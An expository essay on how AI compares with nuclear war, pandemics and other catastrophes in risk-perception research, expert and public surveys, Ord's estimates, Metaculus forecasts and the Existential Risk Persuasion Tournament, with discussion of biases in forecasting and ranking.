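Lay people may also be right to care about more than deaths. They can reasonably care whether people chose a risk and whether those who bear it also benefit. Catastrophic potential matters too, since an accident that destroys a whole town also destroys the institutions that would help survivors recover. Slovic and colleagues add that lay people sometimes have information that experts lack, or are more aware of how inconclusive the science is.

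Unfamiliarity can be a good reason for concern because an accident with a poorly understood technology is evidence about future accidents. People learn little about buses when one skids on ice, but after a partial reactor meltdown that kills one person, they may learn that the engineers understood the reactor less well than they thought. For each of 30 hazards, Slovic and his colleagues asked 78 students how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of similar or worse ones. The ratings correlated at 0.58 with the hazards' scores on dread, 0.71 with those on unfamiliarity and 0.92 with the best combination of the two. In a smaller study, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents. The number of deaths was closely related to how much suffering they thought an accident would cause, but unrelated to how much it would worry them or how much effort they thought society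 should put into preventing another.

Another way to include such concerns is to define risk as a weighted sum,

*R* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*,

where each *x* measures one consequence, such as deaths among the public, deaths among workers, illness or dread, and each *w* is the importance someone attaches to it. Fischhoff and two other colleagues applied this formula to energy technologies and found that their relative riskiness depended on which consequences they included and how they weighted them. No statistic can settle what the weights should be. Two people who agree about every fact can therefore put hazards in different orders without either having made a mistake.

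This defence of lay ratings convincingly describes what people may reasonably care about, but it makes the ratings less useful as evidence of probability. If a risk rating rightly includes consent and fairness, a reader can't also treat it as an estimate of how likely people are to die.

### Averages and individuals

Critics of the psychometric paradigm argue that averaging makes the two factors look more powerful than they are. Slovic and his colleagues tested this on their own data from 95 lay people. Across the 30 hazards, average dread correlated with average perceived risk at 0.68, which means it explained 46% of the differences between hazards. They then took each hazard separately and asked whether the people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier. The typical correlation was 0.19, so dread explained less than 4% of the differences between people judging a typical hazard. For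 the severity of consequences, the correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

Averaging removes the careless answers and personal quirks that blur individual ratings. But the two correlations also differ because one concerns why hazards differ and the other why people differ. Researchers in Santiago, Chile, separated the two effects in *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm*. The scales explained less when the researchers stopped averaging, and less when they examined differences between participants instead of between hazards. The two effects were about equally large. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) is more favourable to the method and finds that its factors explain individual participants' ratings better than researchers had thought.

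Dread may still be important despite the weak correlations within hazards. If everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some people rate it riskier than others do, but it may explain why they all rate it above X-rays. Still, a strong pattern in group averages doesn't show what any particular respondent was thinking. If AI ranks first on average in a poll, some respondents may think an AI catastrophe is likely, while others think it is unlikely but horrifying.

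Critics also think the gap between experts and the public is smaller or less meaningful than the early studies implied. In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately, partly because the groups also differed in social background, which correlates with risk judgments. Wright, Bolger and Rowe report in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* that only one earlier study had tested whether experts estimate the size of risks more accurately. In that study, 15 experts from various fields came closer to the true numbers of deaths than lay people did.

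Despite these criticisms, the 19-place disagreement about nuclear power is hard to dismiss. But the criticisms make it unsafe to assume that the experts' order is correct. The same three researchers conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that experts' probabilities are often invalid in fields with little background data or feedback on outcomes. Human extinction is an extreme example of such a field.

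The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that differences in knowledge explain very little of the variation in perceived risk among the general public. Experts and the public do differ, but he points out that experts may have formed their views first and chosen their careers partly because of them. He has also argued that experts judge most risks much as the public does, but give far lower ratings to the risks they are responsible for managing.

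Self-selection could push experts' views of AI in either direction. People who expect AI to do good have a reason to build it, and people who expect it to end in disaster have a reason to study its dangers. The results of a survey of "AI experts" may therefore depend on which of these people it reaches.

### Ratings of AI

Studies that apply the psychometric approach to AI mostly ask about AI alone. The largest of those described here, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Participants used six-point scales to say how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it was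 for them personally, how useful it was and whether it would be good or bad overall.

These are the average ratings, which Brauner and colleagues converted to a range from −100 to +100:

| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts expected more of the scenarios to happen than the public did, but thought them less risky. They also gave risk less weight when judging overall value. In a regression predicting overall value, the coefficients for risk and benefit were −0.195 and 0.623 among experts, and −0.361 and 0.703 among the public. Benefit counted about 3.2 times as much as risk for experts and about twice as much for the public. Risk and benefit together explained 55% of the variation in the experts' overall judgments and 82% in the public's.

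Experts and the public broadly agreed on which scenarios were more likely, with average ratings that correlated at 0.73, but they differed more on how likely each scenario was. The public gave noticeably higher likelihood ratings than the experts to "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans", the scenarios that matter most for a ranking of catastrophes.

Rowe and Wright's objection applies strongly to this study. Men made up 78% of the experts but 48% of the public, and the median age was 36.5 for the experts and 51 for the public. The researchers recruited the experts through their own networks and from published email addresses, while a survey company recruited the public. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in age, sex or recruitment. The study also used the label "expert" loosely, since 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

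*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found a similar difference in level in a 2025 survey of 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Among practitioners, 46% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 83% of the public. When asked about the future, 51% of practitioners and 77% of the public expected a negative effect. Both groups were broadly worried about the same areas, above all the reliability of information. Participants came through mailing lists, social media and survey-sharing sites, so the percentages may not represent either population well.

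Neither study had people rate AI beside nuclear war, pandemics or asteroids. Few studies rate AI and other catastrophes together on the scales of dread and unfamiliarity, so AI's position on them is largely inferred. An AI that escapes human control would presumably score high on dread, because the risk would be uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially fatal to everyone. It would also presumably score high on unfamiliarity, because it would be new and poorly understood. But a chatbot that writes emails would score very differently, and a respondent who sees only the word "AI" may be thinking of either.

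### Reading a worry scale

If AI comes first when people rate how worried they are about various threats, the result may reflect dread and be weak evidence about probability. In the study by Brauner and colleagues, people who thought the scenarios more likely rated them only slightly riskier. The correlation was 0.21 among the public and 0.14 among the experts, and the experts' figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The test is imperfect because the list mixed welcome and unwelcome developments, but it shows that asking people to rate risk is a poor substitute for asking them about likelihood.

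Greater public concern about AI involves beliefs about probability as well as dread, however. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison that asked about likelihood and harm separately, in which American voters thought AI's society-wide risks were both more likely and more harmful than AI experts did.

Novelty explains high risk ratings less well than people often assume. In the Oregon data, the correlation between how new or old a hazard was and its perceived risk was only 0.05. In 2013, once Fox-Glassman and Weber had allowed for dread, hazards that scored higher on the whole unfamiliarity factor got lower risk ratings. Nuclear power had become much more familiar since 1978, falling to tenth of the 30 activities on unfamiliarity, but people still rated it the second riskiest, after handguns. The order of the 30 activities had changed little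 overall, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. If AI follows the same course, it won't necessarily move down a ranking as people grow used to it.

These findings come from lists that mix everyday dangers with rare disasters. On a list of threats to all of humanity, every item is fatal and kills many people at once, so those features can't distinguish the threats. If qualitative features still influence the order, they must be ones on which the threats differ, such as whether people feel they have any control or whether someone is to blame. For example, people might be angrier about a runaway AI than about an equally deadly and equally likely asteroid, because a company chose to build the AI.

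A risk rating may not show what people want governments to do, either. In 1978, people generally wanted the largest reductions in the hazards they rated riskiest. By 2013, that relationship had almost disappeared. Participants who had rated the risks gave handguns the highest score but thought handguns needed to be only about 1.1 times safer. They thought motor vehicles, which they rated less risky, needed to be almost eight times safer.

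## Risk scholars' lists: the 2008 Oxford survey, The Precipice and Metaculus

Scholars of global catastrophes usually give probabilities instead of ratings, so readers don't have to guess whether a high number means "likely" or "frightening". People who debate AI's rank often cite three sets of probabilities: a survey at an Oxford conference in 2008, the table in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), and forecasts on the website Metaculus.

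### A conference survey

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, call it an informal survey and don't say how many people answered. Participants gave their best guesses of the chance that each of eight kinds of disaster would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. These are the medians:

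| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
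| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

(Molecular nanotechnology means hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom.) The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

AI ranks seventh of the eight causes for a million deaths, joint fifth for a billion and joint first for extinction. It rises because its median was 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction, while the median fell from 10% to 1% for nuclear wars and from 5% to 0.05% for natural pandemics. Respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill the rest. The identical medians for AI could reflect scope insensitivity, but these respondents gave much lower estimates for extinction than for a billion deaths for most other causes, so they probably had a reason for treating AI differently. If that reason is wrong, AI belongs lower on the list.

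The causes also overlap. Deaths in all wars include those in nuclear wars, and the 5% for nanotechnology weapons exceeds the 4% for all wars, which makes sense only if people might also use such weapons outside war. The organisers left asteroids and climate change off the list, though several conference speakers discussed cosmic impacts and some respondents wrote these risks in. AI therefore came joint first among eight causes that the organisers had chosen, seven of them human-made.

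Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, though they acknowledge that some may have meant zero. Suppose five people give AI 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, for a median of 5%, and three others skip the question because they think the idea is absurd. Counting those three as zeros would lower the median to 1.5%. People are more likely to skip a question about superintelligence than one about war, so AI and nanotechnology may rank as high as they do partly because sceptics left those questions blank.

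### Ord's table

Ord worked at the same institute when he wrote *The Precipice*. His table gives the chance that each cause will lead to an existential catastrophe within 100 years:

| Cause | Odds | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
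| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 17% |

Ord asks readers to treat his figures as showing the right order of magnitude, and says each could easily be three times higher or lower. Within that margin, the figure for AI could fall to about 3% and the figure for engineered pandemics could rise to 10%, which would reverse their order at the top of the list. Nuclear war could not overtake AI this way, because AI's figure is 100 times larger. Michael Aird, who reviewed the table in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, finds the margin surprisingly narrow and thinks people may reasonably remain unsure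 even of the orders of magnitude.

Ord estimated the risk from AI at 1 in 10 without calculating it from a model. He started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that AI agents have about a 1 in 2 chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. His estimate therefore implies roughly a 1 in 5 chance that such agents, once built, would cause an existential catastrophe. The 1 in 2 figure is based on surveys of AI researchers, but the 1 in 5 figure is his own judgment, informed by how hard he thinks it will be to give such agents human values.

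Ord's figures also allow for the precautions he expects people to take. He thinks the total risk would be about twice as high if humanity carried on as usual. A danger can therefore rank low in his table either because it is small or because he expects people to deal with it, which matters to anyone using the table to decide where precautions are needed.

The individual figures do fit the total. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding the seven largest is

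0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999³ ≈ 0.82,

which leaves a risk of about 18%, close to Ord's 1 in 6.

The scope of "unaligned AI" is less clear. Ord mostly discusses an AI system that seizes control of the future, but Aird lists other possibilities. A system might make a catastrophic mistake while trying to follow instructions, or it might carry out a malicious owner's instructions. A system with no goals of its own might still destabilise nuclear deterrence. If the 1 in 10 covers only a seizure of control, Ord's total for AI should be higher. Some disasters could also fit under two headings. For example, a pathogen that terrorists designed with an AI's help would presumably count as an engineered pandemic.

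In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones and none had moved far. But he thought the risk from climate change had fallen, since the world was no longer heading for the highest emissions and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how much warming those emissions would cause. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia due to expire in 2026. By his account, nuclear war should therefore now rank above climate change instead of level with it.

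Ord saw no clear direction in the risk from pandemics or from AI. He was reassured about AI partly because language models, unlike the game-playing systems he had in mind when he wrote The Precipice, are not inherently agents. He expected that people could turn them into agents, and companies have since done so.

Both Ord and the 2008 respondents put AI above engineered pandemics and engineered pandemics above nuclear war. But the risk from AI is 5 times the risk from nuclear war in the survey and 100 times in Ord's table. Different definitions can explain part of this gap. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent loss of control that people survive, which adds more to the risk from AI than to the risk from nuclear war. His broader definition can't explain why his figure for nuclear war is a tenth of the survey's, though. Ord says his figure is low because there was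 no known way for a war with current arsenals to kill everyone.

### Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone enter probabilities for future events and publishes a combined forecast for each question. Aird's (2020) database of published risk estimates includes Metaculus forecasts of the probability that no humans will be alive on 1 January 2100. In July 2019 the median was 1% and the mean 8%. A few years later, when one commentator compared Metaculus's forecasts with each other, the combined forecast was 0.3%.

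The forecasts by cause come from the Ragnarök series, a set of linked questions. Forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, then the chance that a particular cause, such as AI, nuclear war or biotechnology, would be responsible, and then the chance that a catastrophe from that cause would kill more than 95% of people. Together these answers imply an overall probability:

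P(over 95% die) = P(catastrophe) × Σ P(cause | catastrophe) × P(over 95% die | catastrophe from that cause).

The commentator found that this came to 12.16% using the ordinary combined forecasts and 3.66% using a version that gives more weight to forecasters with good records. The method of combining the same forecasters' answers therefore changed the result more than threefold.

Both numbers are logically compatible with the 0.3% for extinction, because a fall of 95% would leave about 400 million people alive. All the forecasts can be right if only 1 in 41 such collapses ends in extinction (0.3 ÷ 12.16), or 1 in 12 using the lower figure (0.3 ÷ 3.66). This is plausible for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors in remote places, but harder to believe for AI. If AI accounted for half of the 3.66% and half of those disasters killed everyone, the chance of extinction from AI alone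 would be 0.9%, three times the forecast for all causes together. The difference in definitions could therefore explain the whole gap only if AI disasters usually leave survivors or AI causes few of the collapses.

A similar problem arises with Metaculus forecasts of the existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental task a person can, which ranged from 9.3% to 50% depending on when it arrives. If it arrives this century, even 9.3% fits a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100 only if about 1 in 31 of the resulting existential catastrophes kills everyone by then.

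Forecasters also have little reason to answer questions about extinction honestly. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has probability *p*, enters *q*, and loses points equal to the square of the error. The expected loss is

(1 − *p*)*q*² + *p*(1 − *q*)².

This is smallest when *q* = *p*, so on an ordinary question forecasters do best by entering the probability they believe. But if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to lose points. So only the first part, (1 − *p*)*q*², matters, and it is smallest when *q* = 0, whatever the forecaster believes. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, note that Metaculus asks people to answer this question "in good faith" because it cannot reward them. Some users have joked about entering low numbers, and others suspect that some of them are serious.

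This incentive could also distort the order of the risks. If a nuclear war kills a tenth of humanity, most forecasters will survive to be scored, so they have a reason to answer honestly. If an AI kills everyone, no forecaster will be scored, so self-interested forecasters would understate the risk from AI more than the risk from nuclear war. People who want to draw attention to AI might instead overstate its risk.

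### Dividing up the list

The number of entries that a danger gets on a list can also affect its rank. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support, *s*(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

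If someone splits A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, the parts together usually have more support than the whole:

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂).

A detailed description reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook. For example, people give death from "natural causes" a lower probability than the total they give to death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed a further reason in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). People who have to divide 100% among listed possibilities seem to start with equal shares and then adjust too little towards what they believe. The bias was smaller among people who knew the subject better, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

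Suppose someone believes that AI accounts for 5% of the total risk of extinction, and that the answer they report is 0.6 times the share they believe plus 0.4 times an equal split. (These weights are invented.) If AI is one of five entries on the list, an equal split gives it 20%, so the reported share is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%.

Now suppose the list replaces "AI" with "AI seizes power", "AI causes an accident" and "criminals misuse AI", making seven entries. An equal split gives the three together 3/7, or 43%, and their reported total is

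0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 43% ≈ 20%.

The order can change too. If the same person believes engineered pandemics account for 20% of the risk, they will report 20% on the five-entry list and about 18% on the seven-entry list. AI's combined share goes from well below that of pandemics to slightly above it, although the person's beliefs have not changed.

This probably does not explain AI's place in the 2008 survey. Respondents gave each cause a separate probability instead of dividing up a total, and AI had one entry while nanotechnology and pandemics had two each. Sandberg and Bostrom mention "unpacking bias" as a possible distortion, but here it would have favoured nanotechnology and pandemics over AI.

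In Ord's table AI also has one entry, but "other human-made risks" combines five: dystopian societies, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Ord gives these five a combined risk of 1 in 50, but separate estimates might have added up to more. A different author could reasonably merge nuclear war and engineered pandemics into "weapons of mass destruction", or divide AI into the kinds of disaster that Aird distinguishes. No rule settles how finely to divide the dangers, so it helps to check whether AI would stay first under other sensible divisions. It would stay first if any of the other entries in Ord's table were merged, because its 10% exceeds all of them combined.

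### Calculations beside judgments

Asteroids and AI appear in the same column of Ord's table, but their estimates rest on very different evidence. Beard and his colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put a number on a catastrophe. About 45% relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument, including every source on AI. Researchers studying asteroids and supervolcanoes could start from how often such events have happened. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from past deaths wouldn't work for AI, because the resulting estimate would probably be very low and would apply to present systems, not the future ones people worry about.

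A calculation is not always more trustworthy than a judgment. Beard and his colleagues describe two teams that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

A calculation can also contain a mistake. At the 2008 conference Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg presented their argument, described earlier, that a calculated probability holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Take Ord's figure of one in a million for asteroids, and suppose that the reasoning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and that the risk would then be 1 in 1,000. The full probability is

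0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000002,

which is twice the original figure. The same correction leaves AI at about 10%, so AI goes from being 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids to about 50,000 times. The effect on stellar explosions, at one in a billion, is much larger. Their risk rises a thousandfold to about one in a million, and the gap between them and asteroids shrinks from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 2.

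A 1 in 1,000 chance of error may be too generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In hospitals, staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations. An argument about a catastrophe also needs an adequate theory, a suitable model and correct arithmetic, so the chance that it is sound is

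P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(arithmetic).

Values of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.999 give a 1.2% chance of at least one error. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would reduce the danger.

An estimate of 10% for AI risk could easily be 100 times too high, but it can't be more than 10 times too low, because a probability can't exceed 100%. A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, which Aird includes in his database, gave a range of 0–10% for AI and an estimate of 0.005% for nuclear war. That range could put AI anywhere from first to last in a ranking.

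As with the estimates of causes of death, random error tends to inflate whichever risk comes top, and the effect is strongest for the most uncertain risks. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*, tried to measure the effect with a simulation:

1. Draw the true probabilities of 100 threats from a distribution in which small risks are common and large ones rare.
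2. Multiply each probability by a random error. About two times in three, the estimate is within a factor of 100 of the truth.
3. Rank the threats by their estimates, and compare the top one with its true probability.

In the median run, the top threat's estimate was about 60,000 times too high. In another version, half the threats had firmer evidence, with errors usually within a factor of 10. The top speculative threat then typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-evidenced one, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, so titotal argues that Ord could keep his estimates and still conclude that nuclear war is the greater danger if he thinks the AI figure is much more uncertain.

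The size of the effect depends heavily on the first step, which treats AI as a random draw from a long list of threats, nearly all of them tiny. People who worry about AI usually think it is unusual because it may come to outperform humans at almost everything, so they would start from a higher probability and need a much smaller correction. The blogger concedes that the assumed distribution is the argument's most likely flaw. Errors that push all the estimates in the same direction would also weaken the curse. The factor of 50,000 is therefore not a usable correction, but the simulation shows how even a hundredfold gap between two estimates can be misleading when one is much less certain than the other.

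*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that governments should not use such forecasts at all. It also notes that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about alien invasions. Deciding that AI deserves more attention than aliens is a rough comparative judgment, so governments would still have to make such judgments without the forecasts.

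### Who makes the lists

The agreement between the three lists would be stronger evidence if different kinds of people had made them independently. Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and many Metaculus users who forecast extinction know their work. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen or discussed each other's estimates. Some also put little weight on their own estimates. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who put the expected loss from failing to align AI at about 10% of the future's value, called that figure "kind of a random number" and said he would give different numbers if asked again.

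People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably think such catastrophes are more likely than most people do. This alone would raise all the estimates without changing their order. The selection of attendees would push AI up the ranking only if it favoured people who worry about AI in particular. One way this could happen, as titotal suggests, is that people who expect an AI disaster seek each other out, recruit others and stay in the field, while sceptics get annoyed and leave.

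Changes in the estimates for nanotechnology may show how much a community's interests affect its rankings. In the 2008 survey, nanotechnology weapons tied with AI for first place. Twelve years later, Ord put nanotechnology in a group of five risks that together came to a fifth of his figure for AI. Either the earlier figure reflected what this community was excited about at the time, or its members sensibly changed their minds as nanotechnology made little progress and AI made a lot. Their early attention to AI counts in their favour, since few others in 2008 took AI so seriously, but it doesn't show that 5% was the right probability of extinction.

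Members of the community also disagree with each other. The Oxford philosopher Will MacAskill put the total existential risk this century at 1%, while Ord put it at 17% over a slightly longer period. James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*, put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. Both are far below Ord's figures, but his estimate for AI is still the higher of the two. Fodor considered only one way AI could cause disaster and said that nobody should take his numbers very seriously, so they only weakly support Ord's ranking.

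Asking specialists in each danger would not necessarily give a fairer ranking. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many disputed that it could ever happen. Manheim pressed them to name a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then asked what properties such a disease would need. After that, their estimates agreed reasonably well, though one expert still thought it impossible. They refused to let him quote them because they feared for their reputations. If disease experts hesitate to discuss the worst cases while people who study AI risk discuss them constantly, AI could rank above pandemics partly because of what each profession is comfortable saying.

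## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Many of the people who made the lists above knew each other's work. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists in these risks debate them with superforecasters, few of whom came from the same community. Both groups answered the same questions about AI and nuclear weapons, so their rankings are easier to compare than those of Ord and the 2008 survey.

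### Stages and prizes

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had either earned that label in a 2015 study or done best in the later tournaments of Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company that helped recruit them. The institute found experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. One advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can and often worry about AI.

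The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Participants joined online teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members debated and revised again.
4. Participants settled their final forecasts, which closed on 31 October.

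According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Each team wrote up the best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations, especially those that helped others forecast more accurately, so participants had a reason to share what they knew.

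### Paying people to predict each other

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay participants for accuracy, so for questions about dates after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for how closely they predict other forecasters' answers. Each participant gave their own forecast, then predicted the forecasts of the experts and of the superforecasters.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why scoring forecasts this way might encourage honest work. In their simplest version, forecasters with good records form two separate teams, and each is paid more for a forecast closer to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to study the question carefully does best by studying it carefully too.

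The paper includes a small model. Suppose that a forecaster's evidence suggests the answer θᵢ, that the true answer is θ and that the average forecast of the others is *m*. A forecast *f* costs the forecaster

α(*f* − θ)² + π(*f* − *m*)²,

where α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π measures the size of the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the forecaster expects θ and *m* to be:

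*f* = (α E[θ] + π E[*m*]) / (α + π).

If everyone's evidence is unbiased, the forecaster's best guess for both θ and *m* is θᵢ, so the forecaster does best by honestly reporting θᵢ. A larger prize also makes it worth spending more time on research.

Forecasters who think the others are biased no longer do best by reporting their true beliefs. Suppose someone believes that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, expects the others to average 1%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth. The best forecast to submit is then (5% + 4 × 1%) / 5 = 1.8%. Karger and his colleagues reply that the temptation to shift a forecast this way is weak when everyone in the contest has a good record. The tournament also reduced the temptation by collecting people's own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts. But the reciprocal score then rewarded only the predictions,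 and the published risk estimates come from people's own forecasts.

Reciprocal scoring can also fail in other ways. Three people asked to predict how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century would match each other perfectly if they all lazily answered zero. Including one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent can prevent this, because they then have to do the research to match that person's answer. Friends on different teams could also agree on their answers in advance, but organisers can make this harder by hiding who is on which team.

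A forecaster with private information has a reason to ignore it, since the other team won't have seen it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. However, large teams don't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

Karger and his colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. The participants forecast things like COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices for the end of that month. Some could win a prize for being closest to the actual outcome (ordinary scoring), some for being closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the rest entered a random draw. The median error scores, in standard deviations, were −0.53 for ordinary scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the random draw, where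 lower is better. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes that people thought possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring but better than the random draw.

This experiment is reassuring about short-run questions, but its results don't transfer easily to questions about extinction. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what actually happened, so predicting the panel's forecasts was almost the same task as predicting the events. By contrast, nobody in the tournament will win or lose anything based on what happens in 2100.

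In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. For extinction from AI by 2100, the five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores gave a median of 0.24%, against 3% for all 29 AI experts. The 16 superforecasters with the best scores gave 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. Hadshar and the institute think this might justify giving more weight to the lower figures, but they also offer another explanation, which is that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

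### The estimates for 2100

These are the median estimates of the chance that each cause will lead to catastrophe or extinction by 2100 (a dash marks a missing figure):

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, domain experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
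| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | — | 0.01% | — |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | — | 0.0018% | — |
| Both kinds of pathogen | 1.8% | — | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | — | 0.0043% | — |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Climate change is absent because experts told the organisers that its effects would be too slow to kill a tenth of humanity within five years. The organisers also kept the pathogen questions out of the debates because they feared that participants would give someone dangerous ideas. The pathogen figures come from a survey after the tournament, so participants had not debated them as they had the AI and nuclear weapons figures.

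In the experts' columns, about 30 AI experts estimated the risk from AI, 13 nuclear experts the risk from nuclear weapons, and seven biorisk experts the risk from pathogens, so no single group ranked all the risks. If AI experts exaggerate the danger they study more than nuclear experts do, AI will rank too high, even if every expert would rank the risks correctly when asked about all of them. The superforecasters' columns don't have this problem, because mostly the same people judged every risk.

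With that reservation, both groups ranked AI as the greatest extinction risk. The superforecasters' estimate for AI was 5.1 times their estimate for nuclear weapons, and the domain experts' was 5.5 times theirs, although the experts' estimates for both risks were more than seven times higher than the superforecasters'. On these two risks, the groups resemble Judges A and B in the invented example.

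The groups disagree about how pathogens compare with nuclear weapons. Superforecasters thought extinction from pathogens about a sixth as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, but the biorisk experts' estimate (1.01%) is almost twice the nuclear experts' (0.55%). Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, reports that every group considered biological risk less likely to cause extinction than nuclear or AI risk. The domain experts' estimates contradict this, though a median from seven people could easily have come out differently.

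Which risk divides the groups most also depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or ratios. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points. In ratios, they were furthest apart on pathogens, where the experts' extinction estimate was about 85 times the superforecasters', compared with 7.9 times for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear weapons.

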